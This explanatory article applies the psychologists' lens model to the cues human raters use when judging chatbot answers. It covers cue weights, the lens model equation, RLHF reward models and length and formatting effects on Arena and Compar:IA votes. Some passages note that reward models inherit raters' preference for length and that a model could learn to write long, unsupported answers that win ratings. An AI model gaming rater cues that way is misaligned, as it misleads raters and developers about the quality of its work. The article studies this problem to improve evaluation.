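# Which cues human raters use when judging AI outputs

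## What does it mean for a rater to use a cue?

Companies that build language models ask people to rate the models' answers, and use the ratings to compare and train models. Often the quality that matters is not visible in the answer. For example, a rater who does not already know whether a medical claim is true cannot tell from the text, but can see how long the answer is, how it is laid out, how sure it sounds and whether it agrees with the person who asked. Psychologists call such visible signs cues. Researchers study how much ratings depend on these cues and how well the cues indicate the quality that matters.

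Surge AI, a company that sells ratings by experts, published an example from Arena (formerly LMArena), a public website where visitors compare chatbots. A visitor asked for the top five companies to work for. One answer was a long bulleted list that placed Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple first to fifth on each of the 2022 lists from Fortune, Glassdoor and LinkedIn. It also gave salary figures and listed "unlimited vacation days" at Google. The other answer, in plain prose, named companies that do top those lists and included a warning that rankings change from year to year. The visitor voted for the bulleted answer, though according to Surge nothing in it was true. Surge runs a rival leaderboard and chose the example to make a point, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

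The visitor could see the bullets, the figures, the confident tone and the caveat, but had to infer or look up whether Fortune really put Google first in 2022. How much a rater has to infer depends on knowledge and effort. In Surge's second example, the winning answer said a 9-inch round cake pan was equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Anyone can check that with a calculator, since the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In a third example, an answer about dopamine receptors included working links to PubMed, a database of medical papers. Any reader could see the links, but Surge's raters, who were specialists in pharmacology and neuroscience, had to open them to find out that the papers had nothing to do with the claims.

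### How people rate answers

The most common format is a choice between two answers. *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page on Arena's site, describes a procedure in which a visitor types a question, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes before the site names the models. Visitors can also call a tie or reject both answers. In other designs, raters report how strong their preference is. NVIDIA gives raters five options from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", and recommends human votes when there is no ground truth to score against.

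Some researchers ask raters for a number instead. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people each held several conversations with chatbots. Up to four models answered a person's opening message, and the person scored every answer from 1 to 100. For safety, developers often ask for a label. DeepMind's 2022 raters said whether an answer broke particular rules, such as a ban on threatening statements or on financial advice. Where correctness is the point, researchers may give raters the correct answer. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, a 2026 paper on model training, raters saw the reference answer next to the two candidates and were told to consider length and formatting only if the candidates tied on the main criteria. With the reference answer and these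 instructions, they had much less to infer than a visitor to Arena.

The raters differ too. Arena's visitors are unpaid volunteers. Surge's experts grade answers in their own fields and, by the company's account, can spend hours on one response. In between are the paid annotators who produced the training data for early chatbots, and developers chose them in different ways. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI in 2022 compared applicants' rankings with its own researchers' and counted agreement below 75% against them. Anthropic, in the same year, chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

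Ratings enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Coyne's outline, people first rank several answers to the same prompt. If more than one person ranked them, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They then build a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that it is more likely to give answers with a high predicted rating. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. Both approaches rely only on the ratings, so the model can pick up the raters' habits. Votes on public sites also matter to developers, since Arena sells evaluations based on human feedback to the laboratories whose models it ranks.

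### The lens model

Psychologists have a standard way to describe judgments like these, called the lens model. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, describes a person who wants to know something they can't observe directly, such as tomorrow's temperature. This is the criterion. The person judges it from cues they can observe, such as today's temperature. The cues stand between the criterion and the judgment like a lens between an object and its image. For a rater of AI answers, the criterion might be factual correctness, the cues might be length, bullet points and tone, and the judgment is the rating.

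Write *Y*ₑ for the criterion, *Y*ₛ for the rating and *X*ᵢ for one of the cues. Three correlations, each taken over a set of answers, then describe the situation:

- cue validity, *r*(*X*ᵢ, *Y*ₑ): how strongly the cue goes with the criterion;
- cue utilisation, *r*(*X*ᵢ, *Y*ₛ): how strongly the cue goes with the ratings;
- achievement, *r*ₐ = *r*(*Y*ₑ, *Y*ₛ): how strongly the ratings go with the criterion, in other words how accurate they are.

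A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. All three correlations need many answers, so a single vote, like the one for the invented company rankings, has no cue utilisation. A cue's validity also depends on the set of answers being judged. Length may be a decent sign of quality in students' essays but useless for comparing chatbots that all write at length.

A rater's utilisation of a cue can be higher or lower than the cue's validity. *Represented but misread* (2026) shows both mismatches, though its judges were language models rather than people. It applied the lens model to how they told truthful reviews from false ones. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, every model took long, detailed reviews as truthful, although that cue had a validity of only .03. The models ignored first-person pronouns, the best single cue in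 the set, with a correlation of −.33.

Real cues are messier than the three formulas suggest. They overlap, since long answers tend to have more headings and more facts. One cue can also have several causes, as when an answer is long because it is thorough or because it is padded. People may also judge the same material differently on another day. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), which presents a version of the model for judgments about AI systems, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues stress that a good cue helps only a rater who can access it and notices it. The mismatched PubMed papers were an excellent cue, but seeing it took a click. Schlicker and colleagues also point out that people use human-likeness as a cue although it need not be valid, since a designer can make any system seem human, whatever it is able to do. Similarly, bullet points can be added to any answer,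 whatever its quality.

The lens image came from the Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider, who described in 1926 how a lens brings together the rays that spread from one point of an object. His colleague Egon Brunswik published a provisional lens model in 1934 and a full one in 1952, and the model became known by Brunswik's name. Wolf (2003), in *Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik*, says Heider had the idea first and explains why he was unhappy with Brunswik's version. Brunswik gave the objects outside the person as much weight as the person. Heider, who thought perception worked more like solving a puzzle, wrote "Distorted lens analogy" in his notebooks and complained that Brunswik treated cues as separate signals that add up. Wolf disagrees, because he reads Brunswik's theory as allowing one cue to substitute for another, and not mechanically. Whether or not Heider's complaint is fair to Brunswik,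 it has some force when researchers study ratings by counting cues, because a rater may take in an answer as a whole, and a tally of word counts and headings can miss that.

Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond extended the model from perception to professional judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond measured each clinician's achievement by correlating the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, and the median was 0.47.

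That result looks mediocre partly because the inkblots contained limited information about IQ. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, report that the best linear formula for predicting IQ from the four factors reached 0.479, hardly more than the median clinician. When the clinicians also had the verbal record of the test, their median rose to 0.64. Poor cues therefore accounted for much of the inaccuracy, but not all of it, because some clinicians relied on invalid cues and others neglected valid ones. Raters of AI answers can also be inaccurate because the available cues are poor or because they use those cues badly. The lens model equation, which Hammond and his colleagues published in 1964, distinguishes these reasons by splitting achievement into parts.

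### What a rating is supposed to match

Hammond could check the judgments against IQ scores. In another study from his group, clinicians used psychological tests to judge patients' responses to surgical anaesthesia, and no objective outcome was available. Hammond could see how far a medic and a psychologist agreed, but not which of them was right. Dhami and Mumpower note that this one-sided design became the most widely used version of the lens model. It measures cue utilisation, but without a criterion it cannot measure validity or achievement.

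Sometimes, as with correctness, a criterion exists and researchers only have to measure it. They can even build it in. For the 2025 study *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, researchers planted factual errors in one of two similar answers, so they knew which was worse. When raters did not call a tie, they agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time.

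No outside fact settles which of two answers a person would rather receive, and the person may not have a settled preference either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not hold, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever came to mind. They accept that many ratings do reflect something stable, especially when one answer is clearly good and the other clearly bad. In a small retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 project on chatbots that remember their users, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had first rated one answer "much" better and 59% where they had rated it "slightly" better. These numbers are rough because only ten people took part, but a slight preference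 seems to be a poor standard for measuring anyone's accuracy.

Judgments of safety or trustworthiness fall somewhere in between. Schlicker and colleagues treat trustworthiness as real but relative to the judge's own standards. In their example, a novice may rightly trust a diagnostic system that is 85% accurate because it is more accurate than the novice, while an expert may need 95%. The novice and the expert can therefore disagree about whether the system is trustworthy even if both read the cues correctly.

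It is not always clear what it would mean for a rater to be wrong. Coyne answers this by asking what the rating is for. Raters may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time for. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

| What the rating is for | Example from Coyne | When the rater is wrong |
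|---|---|---|
| Extending the developers' judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The developers would have chosen otherwise |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | The dosage is not what the rater thinks |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | The rater misjudges what the community thinks |
| Authority | Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | No outside standard applies, provided the view is a reasonable one |

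Raters seldom learn which of these jobs they have. In 2022, OpenAI instructed them to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne argues that a rater could not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal sense of the words. Ghafouri and colleagues add that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A rater who always reads it as "informative" will look consistent but may be rating something other than what the developer intended. If that rater favours long answers and a colleague favours warm ones, they may be using cues equally well to judge different criteria.

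A single overall vote also mixes facts with values. Hammond met this problem in the 1970s, when Denver was disputing whether its police should get a new type of bullet. Policy makers and ballistics experts were each making judgments that belonged to the other. He and Leonard Adelman asked the policy makers how much weight to give stopping power and the risks of injury, asked the experts to rate each bullet on those points, and combined the answers. A vote on Arena combines both kinds of judgment in one click. The visitor who chose the invented company rankings may have liked the layout, and no one can correct them about that. But the question was about actual companies, and it is hard to believe the visitor wanted made-up ones.

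Surge proposes judging answers by which one you would still be glad of a month later, a criterion under which even a preference can be mistaken. The standard is reasonable, but Arena's visitors did not choose it. Likewise, Surge's own staff disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes, but those votes were errors only where both sides were judging the same thing and Surge was right.

### Correlation, cause and error

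Surge writes that the visitor voted for the wrong answer about the cake pans because it looked more confident. The answer was certainly wrong about the size of the pans, but the explanation for the vote is a guess. The visitor may have assumed that two 9-inch pans hold about the same amount. One vote also doesn't show that confident answers win more often in general. Accounts of raters' cues often treat these claims as one, but each needs its own evidence.

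The easiest claim to establish is that a cue correlates with ratings. Chen and colleagues found that length, formatting and refusal language were associated with PRISM scores at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities people had said they cared about. They compared answers to the same prompt that the same person had rated, which removes differences between prompts and between people, but not other differences that come with length. For example, a longer answer may contain more information, and a rater who wants information will then score it higher without considering its length.

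Putting all the measured cues into one regression helps only partly. Hammond and his colleagues recognised that when cues are correlated in real life, their effects are hard to separate. Dhami and Mumpower also repeat psychologist Berndt Brehmer's warning that a regression that predicts people's judgments does not show that people reach them by weighing and adding cues. To show that a cue causes higher ratings, a researcher has to change only that cue, for instance by giving some raters a text with bullet points and others the same text without them. This is hard to do with length, because a longer answer tends to be either more informative or more repetitive.

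A cue that has been shown to influence raters does not necessarily mislead them. If the longer answer is correct in 60% of pairs, a rater who has only length to go on and always picks the longer answer will be wrong 40% of the time, but could not have done better. To show that the cue misleads, a researcher needs to know which answers are correct as well as which ones raters chose, and has to find that raters rely on the cue more than its validity justifies. If the longer answer is correct in only half the pairs, always picking it is no better than tossing a coin, and it does harm whenever it overrides something the rater could have checked, such as the size of a pan.

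## How are a rater's cue weights and accuracy calculated?

To find out how much a rater relies on each cue, researchers usually measure the cues in many answers and calculate which weights best reproduce the person's ratings. Psychologists call this judgment analysis or policy capturing, and they used it to study doctors, bankers and weather forecasters long before people rated chatbots. For example, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists a 1974 study in which three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides. The analysis covered nine cues, and the criterion for accuracy was how many months the patients lived.

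With AI answers in place of slides, the procedure has four steps.

1. Measure the cues. A researcher counts the words, headings and sources in each answer, and asks people or a program to score cues that are harder to count, such as tone. It helps to standardise each cue by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above average, whether the cue is length or tone.
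2. Regress the ratings on the cues. The researcher looks for the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the ratings, which in practice means making the squared errors as small as possible.
3. Regress the criterion on the same cues, over the same answers. Someone first has to establish independently how correct each answer is. The weights that come out are the best ones for a rater who has only these cues to go on.
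4. Compare the two sets of weights.

Written out for *k* cues, the regressions are:

*Y*ₛ = *b*ₛ₁*X*₁ + … + *b*ₛₖ*X*ₖ + *e*ₛ (for the ratings)

*Y*ₑ = *b*ₑ₁*X*₁ + … + *b*ₑₖ*X*ₖ + *e*ₑ (for the criterion)

The *b*'s are the weights, and the *e*'s are residuals, the parts of the rating and of the criterion that the cues don't explain. If the cues are uncorrelated and every variable is standardised, each weight equals a simple correlation, so the *b*ₛ's are the cue utilisations and the *b*ₑ's are the cue validities. If the cues are correlated, the weights and the correlations differ, sometimes by a lot.

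### The lens model equation

Comparing the weights tells a researcher where a rater departs from the best policy, but not how much accuracy the departure costs. For that, psychologists use the lens model equation, which Ledyard Tucker put into its standard form in 1964:

*r*ₐ = *G*·*R*ₑ·*R*ₛ + *C*·√(1 − *R*ₑ²)·√(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The left side is achievement. The terms on the right are:

- *R*ₑ, predictability: the correlation between the criterion and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it. It limits what anyone can achieve by weighing and adding these cues. In Hammond's inkblot study it was 0.479.
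- *R*ₛ, consistency: the correlation between the ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It is below 1 if the rater treats similar answers differently on different occasions. It is also below 1 if the rater uses a cue that nobody measured, or combines cues in a way that a sum can't express.
- *G*, matching: the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the rater's weights are proportional to the best ones, even if they are all smaller.
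- *C*: the correlation between the two residuals. It is positive if the rater picks up something about correctness that the measured cues miss, as when someone works out the area of a cake pan and sees that the answer is wrong.

The equation holds exactly for any set of answers, as long as both regressions are linear and use the same cues. This is because least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every cue in the regression, and so with both weighted sums. The correlation between the ratings and the criterion therefore comes only from the correlation between their weighted sums and the correlation between their residuals. If both variables are standardised, the weighted sums have standard deviations *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ, and the residuals' standard deviations are the two square roots in the equation. Multiplying each pair of standard deviations by the matching correlation, *G* or *C*, gives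 the equation's two terms.

*Noise and SJT* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) compares these terms with those in *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about unwanted variation in judgments. Doherty and colleagues use 1 − *R*ₑ² to estimate what the book calls objective ignorance, and 1 − *R*ₛ² to estimate occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments from one occasion to another. They find nothing in the book that corresponds to *G*. That would be a serious omission when studying raters of AI answers, because a rater can be perfectly consistent and still give length far too much weight.

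A researcher can safely treat 1 − *R*ₛ² as noise only if they have measured the cues that matter. A more direct check is to show raters some cases twice. In one study on Kaufmann and Wittmann's list, nine physicians estimated the probability of heart disease for 280 patient profiles, with 60 replications. If a rater gives an answer the same unusual score both times, something other than carelessness explains the score.

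### An example with two cues

Suppose a researcher measures two uncorrelated, standardised cues: the length of an answer and the amount of checkable evidence in it. The correlations, which are invented, are:

| Cue | Correlation with correctness | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Checkable evidence | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The rater relies mostly on length, which says little about correctness, and gives evidence half as much weight. Because the cues are uncorrelated, the components follow directly:

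*R*ₑ = √(0.1² + 0.6²) = √0.37 ≈ 0.61

*R*ₛ = √(0.6² + 0.3²) = √0.45 ≈ 0.67

*G* = (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) / (*R*ₑ × *R*ₛ) = 0.24 / 0.41 ≈ 0.59

If *C* is 0, achievement is 0.59 × 0.61 × 0.67, or 0.24. If matching were perfect and consistency stayed the same, achievement would be 0.61 × 0.67, or 0.41. To reach 0.41, the rater would have to lower the weight of length to 0.11 and raise the weight of evidence to 0.66.

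If the rater ignored length but kept the same weight on evidence and remained as erratic as before, achievement would fall from 0.24 to 0.225, because length was a weak sign of correctness. If length's validity had been zero instead of 0.1, ignoring it would have raised achievement from 0.18 to 0.225. In both cases, the rater would have to gain most of the missing accuracy by giving evidence more weight.

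The equation also gives the accuracy of a formula that replaces the rater. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. They take the weights from the regression of the ratings and apply them mechanically to every case. The formula is perfectly consistent, so *R*ₛ is 1 and its achievement is *G*·*R*ₑ. In the example that is 0.36, 50% higher than the rater's 0.24, even though the formula overweights length just as the rater does. A reward model is also a model of its raters, though a much more flexible one, and it too can be more consistent than they are while still overweighting length as much as they do.

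A rater can outperform such a formula only through *C*. In the example, a *C* of 0.2 would add about 0.12 to the rater's achievement, making it equal to the formula's. In one study on Kaufmann and Wittmann's list, clinicians and students who estimated patients' IQ from Rorschach profiles did outperform the linear models of their own judgments, by 0.14 to 0.19 in achievement.

### From scores to votes

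When raters choose between two answers instead of giving scores, researchers use logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a choice, and enter each cue as a difference, such as the number of words in answer A minus the number in answer B. If *p* is the probability that the rater chooses A, the model is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = (*m*ᴀ − *m*ʙ) + *b*₁·(difference in cue 1) + *b*₂·(difference in cue 2) + …

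The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of choosing A. The terms *m*ᴀ and *m*ʙ are scores for the language models that wrote the answers. They represent whatever makes a model's answers popular apart from the measured cues. With only these scores, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. Arena adds differences in length and formatting and calls this style control.

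If length is measured in standard deviations, a coefficient of 0.4 on length means that each extra standard deviation multiplies an answer's odds of winning by *e* to the power 0.4, or about 1.5. The change in probability depends on the starting probability. A 50% chance of winning rises to 60%, but an 80% chance rises only to 86%. A coefficient of 0 leaves the odds unchanged, and a negative one lowers them.

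The regression includes a score for each model because a better model may also write longer answers. Without these scores, the regression would attribute to length votes that the model won by being better. The scores make the length coefficient depend on whether a model does better against the same opponent when its answer is longer than usual. If one model's answers were always exactly 200 words longer than another's, votes between those two could not separate the effect of length from the effects of the models' other differences.

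To find the validities, the researcher takes the pairs in which exactly one answer is correct and runs the same regression with "A is correct" in place of "the rater chose A". Random voting pulls all the coefficients in the regression of votes towards zero, so a small coefficient on length may mean only that the voters were careless. It is therefore safer to compare the two regressions by the ratios between their coefficients than by the coefficients' sizes. If length has twice the coefficient of evidence in the votes and a sixth of it in the correctness data, the raters give length too much weight relative to evidence, however noisy their votes are. The lens model equation doesn't carry over exactly to logistic regressions, but accuracy on pairs can be reported simply as the share in which the rater chose the correct answer.

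A visitor who votes three times on a public site provides far too little data for an individual analysis, so researchers pool votes across visitors. The pooled weights may not describe any individual visitor. If greater length multiplied the odds of a response being chosen by 1.5 for half of the visitors and divided them by 1.5 for the other half, the pooled coefficient for length would be about zero, even though every visitor was using length.

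### How well people usually do

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, indicate how large the components usually are. The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers 78 papers from 1954 to 2006 that had measured both the judgments and the criterion. Those papers included 259 environments, meaning judgment tasks under particular conditions. On average, 19 people took part in each environment and made 88 judgments each. The article published under the same title in 2008 covers 249 environments from 86 papers and also describes average achievement as fairly high.

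*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) used stricter inclusion criteria. It excluded studies in which people learned during the task how accurate they were, since most professionals get little such feedback. This left 31 studies and 49 tasks. The meta-analysis also corrected the averages for measurement error, which tends to make correlations look smaller than they are.

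| Average | Karelaia and Hogarth, all environments | Karelaia and Hogarth, no chance to learn | Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, uncorrected | Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement (*r*ₐ) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching (*G*) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Consistency (*R*ₛ) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Predictability (*R*ₑ) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
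| *C* | 0.05 | 0.09 | not analysed | not analysed |

Raters of AI answers seldom find out whether they were right, so the three columns on the right are the better comparison. Achievement there is around 0.4, although no single component looks bad, because the components are multiplied together. Three components of 0.8, for example, give an achievement of only 0.51.

Karelaia and Hogarth report that, across environments, achievement correlated more strongly with matching (*G*, 0.77) than with consistency (0.52) or predictability (0.40). Matching averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more, which may be a problem for raters who judge whole pages of text. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the tasks, experts matched the best weights no better than novices did, though they applied their own weights more consistently. Expertise may still help in rating AI answers,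 because an expert may know that a claim is false without having to infer it from cues.

Inconsistency also lowered the judges' accuracy. The judges' linear models had an average validity, *G*·*R*ₑ, of 0.64, while the judges themselves averaged 0.55. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that only a test on new cases can properly establish that a model outperforms the judge.

None of these studies involved AI answers, and the results behind the averages vary widely. In the uncorrected figures of Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, achievement ranged from 0.22 in psychology, where many of the tasks were to predict violence, to 0.50 in business. Many studies did not report how reliable their measurements were, so the corrections rely partly on guesses, such as a reliability of 0.90 for the judgments in some fields. Karelaia and Hogarth had to work with group averages because few papers gave results for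 individuals, and they assumed that *C* was zero in many experiments that had not reported it. They also used significance tests that treat the environments as a random sample, an assumption they call "patently" false. The averages can help show whether a result for people who rate AI answers is unusual, but they can't replace measurements of those raters.

### Correlated and missing cues

The two-cue example was easy because length and evidence were unrelated, but in real answers they are probably correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, and a rater gives evidence a weight of 0.6 and ignores length. Length will still correlate with the ratings, at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A regression that includes both cues should give length a weight of zero, but only if the researcher has measured evidence well. If the measure is a count of links, and some of the links lead to irrelevant papers, the regression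 may give length some of the weight that belongs to evidence.

Correlated cues also make the weights less precise. When two cues have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of each weight is about 15% larger than with uncorrelated cues, and at 0.9 it is more than twice as large. Two studies of similar votes can then give different results on whether people like long answers or answers with many headings, when neither has enough data to separate the two effects.

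Correlation between cues can also make *G* overstate how well a rater's weights match the correct ones. With the same regression weights as in the example, but a correlation of 0.8 between length and evidence, *G* would be 0.94 instead of 0.59, even though the rater would still give length twice as much weight as evidence. That weighting would hardly matter as long as long answers were also the well-supported ones, but it would matter a great deal once a model learned to write long answers without evidence. Correlated cues do not guarantee a high *G*, however. Karelaia and Hogarth found a lower average *G* in tasks with correlated cues (0.76 to 0.78) than in tasks with uncorrelated cues (0.89), partly because the tasks with correlated cues also had more cues.

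An omitted cue that is related to a measured cue distorts the measured cue's weight. For example, length may receive weight that belongs to the information in an answer. An omitted cue that is unrelated to the measured cues ends up in the residuals, where it lowers *R*ₛ and, if it is valid, raises *C*. Karelaia and Hogarth found that *C* averaged 0.13 when people had to work out the cues for themselves, compared with 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. They took this to mean that judges were using information the investigators had not included. Raters of AI answers also nearly always have to work out the cues for themselves.

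Measuring more cues makes it easier for a regression to fit a rater's answers by chance. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a study in which insurance managers judged the prospects of up to 200 salesmen on up to 64 cues. With 64 cues and 200 cases, a regression would typically find an *R*ₛ of about 0.57 even if the managers had answered at random. Researchers who use many cues, including those who let a program search for them, therefore need to test the weights on answers that weren't used to estimate them.

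Another complaint is that people may not have fixed weights. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, argue that regression cannot detect when a person switches from one cue to another, which Brunswik thought people do all the time. A rater might check the sources when there are some and judge by tone when there are none. A regression would give both cues a middling weight and make the rater look inconsistent. People may also stop at the first cue that separates the options and ignore the rest. Scholten and colleagues cite experiments in which more than half of the participants did this, but only when looking up cues was costly, the cues appeared one after another and people got feedback. In the other conditions most people weighed and added the cues, so a linear model is often a reasonable summary. They also note that people who don't know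 a task well tend to begin with the cues that stand out, whether or not those cues are valid. New raters' weights may therefore shift as they gain experience, and an average over the whole period would hide the change.

### Which answers people rate

Brunswik thought psychologists should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. To find out how well someone judges in ordinary life, they should use cases whose cues have the same ranges, and the same relations to each other, as in ordinary life. He called this representative design. In their guide to the lens model, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues regret that many judgment analyses that cite Brunswik don't use it.

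The choice of answers affects both the cues' validities and the weights raters give them. If a researcher selects pairs in which a confident answer is wrong and a hesitant one is right, the selection itself gives confidence a negative validity. Such pairs can test whether raters are able to resist confidence, but they don't measure raters' accuracy on ordinary answers.

Even a neutral choice of answers can change the results. Suppose the rater in the two-cue example keeps the same habits but judges a new set of answers whose lengths vary only half as much. The correlation between length and ratings falls from 0.6 to 0.35, and someone comparing the two sets might conclude that the rater now cares less about length. The weight per additional word stays the same, which is a good reason to report weights in the original units as well.

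Laboratory tasks can differ greatly from ordinary ones. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, 62% of the laboratory studies used entirely uncorrelated cues, while none of the field studies did. Among environments with highly correlated cues, average achievement was 0.36 in the laboratory and 0.61 in the field, although one of these two groups had only seven environments.

For AI ratings, whether a sample is representative depends on what the results will be used for. A developer who wants to know how raters' habits will affect training needs a sample of the prompts and answers that will go into training. The sample also goes out of date, because each new generation of models may write differently. If today's models can all produce tidy headings, headings may no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones, even if they did in 2023.

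### Rewriting an answer to change one cue

Because a regression can't rule out unmeasured causes, researchers also rewrite answers to change a single cue. For example, they might put the sentences of a plain answer into bullet points, then ask raters to compare one of the two versions, chosen at random, with the same rival answer. If the plain version wins 50% of its votes and the bulleted version wins 58%, the bulleted version's odds of winning are about 1.4 times as high. With enough votes to rule out chance, researchers can attribute the difference to the bullet points, because the model, the prompt and the rival answer were the same.

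It is harder to say that the bullet points caused it. A rewrite often changes more than the researcher wanted, and not only when the cue is length:

- Taking out "probably" makes an answer sound more confident, but it also changes the claim. An answer that was right to be unsure may now be wrong.
- Bullet points tend to break up an argument, so connecting words such as "because" disappear.
- A language model that does the rewriting may correct mistakes or leave its own turns of phrase.

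To deal with some of this, researchers can measure the other cues before and after the change, and ask someone who doesn't know the study's purpose to check that both versions make the same claims. They can also have the same writer or program rewrite both versions, one with bullet points and one without, so that both reflect the same writing habits. Showing raters the two versions side by side is more sensitive than showing them to separate groups, but it makes the manipulation so obvious that raters can hardly judge anything except the bullet points.

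Rewriting answers also works against representative design. Changing one cue while holding the others constant breaks up the combinations in which cues normally occur, and may produce answers that no model would write, such as 800 words of padding around a single fact. The cue may affect ratings of these answers more or less than it affects ratings of normal ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by starting with a broad sample of real answers and making changes no larger than the differences between them.

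A rater who has learned that well-organised answers are more often right will prefer the better-organised of two versions even when both make the same claims. Any preference between them looks like an error, because the two versions are equally correct. To find out whether the rater's habit is a mistake, researchers have to use answers that nobody has rewritten.

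## How much do length and formatting sway human votes?

Most of what researchers know about how length and formatting affect votes comes from public voting sites, where people compare unedited answers. In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, surprisingly ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group behind the site, examined whether presentation could explain these rankings.

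### Style control at Arena

LMSYS added four cues to the Bradley-Terry regression: an answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each cue entered as a relative difference, which for length is:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

On this measure, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, compared with 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then standardised the differences to make the coefficients comparable.

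| Cues in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four cues in the regression, an answer that was one standard deviation longer had about 1.28 times the odds of winning, which raises an even chance to 56%. The same increase in lists raises an even chance to less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out, formatting looked more important, and the coefficient for lists was more than three times as large.

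Adjusting for length and formatting changed some models' ranks substantially. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A model's adjusted rank depends on which cues the regression includes. Claude 3 Opus would have ranked 14th after adjusting for length alone and 8th after adjusting for formatting alone.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and tone to the analysis. A language model sorted the chatbots' tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The next largest was −0.043, for a negative tone, and the coefficient for emoji was practically zero. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for their enthusiastic style, dropped in the adjusted ranking, while the drier Claude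 3.7 rose.

Tone appears to have a larger effect in the raw results, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But raw win rates don't adjust for which models wrote the enthusiastic answers or how long those answers were. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this happened because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun, in which case the rude answer did what they wanted.

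Longer answers also tended to win on a rival site run by the data company Scale AI, which asks people to compare two answers in the middle of an ordinary conversation. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These figures are also raw. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

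Scale AI's users also preferred answers with more formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of careful thinking, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

### The French votes

The most detailed analysis so far uses data from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from French-language conversations in which the user picked a winner. They measured only the text on the screen when the user voted, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards. The rankings cover the 116 models with at least 100 votes each.

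Besides length and formatting, the researchers measured readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. Their main measure of variety is the moving-average type-token ratio, which is the share of distinct words in a 50-word window, averaged as the window moves through the text. A plain ratio of distinct words to all words falls as a text gets longer, because words recur, but the moving average had almost no relation to length in these data.

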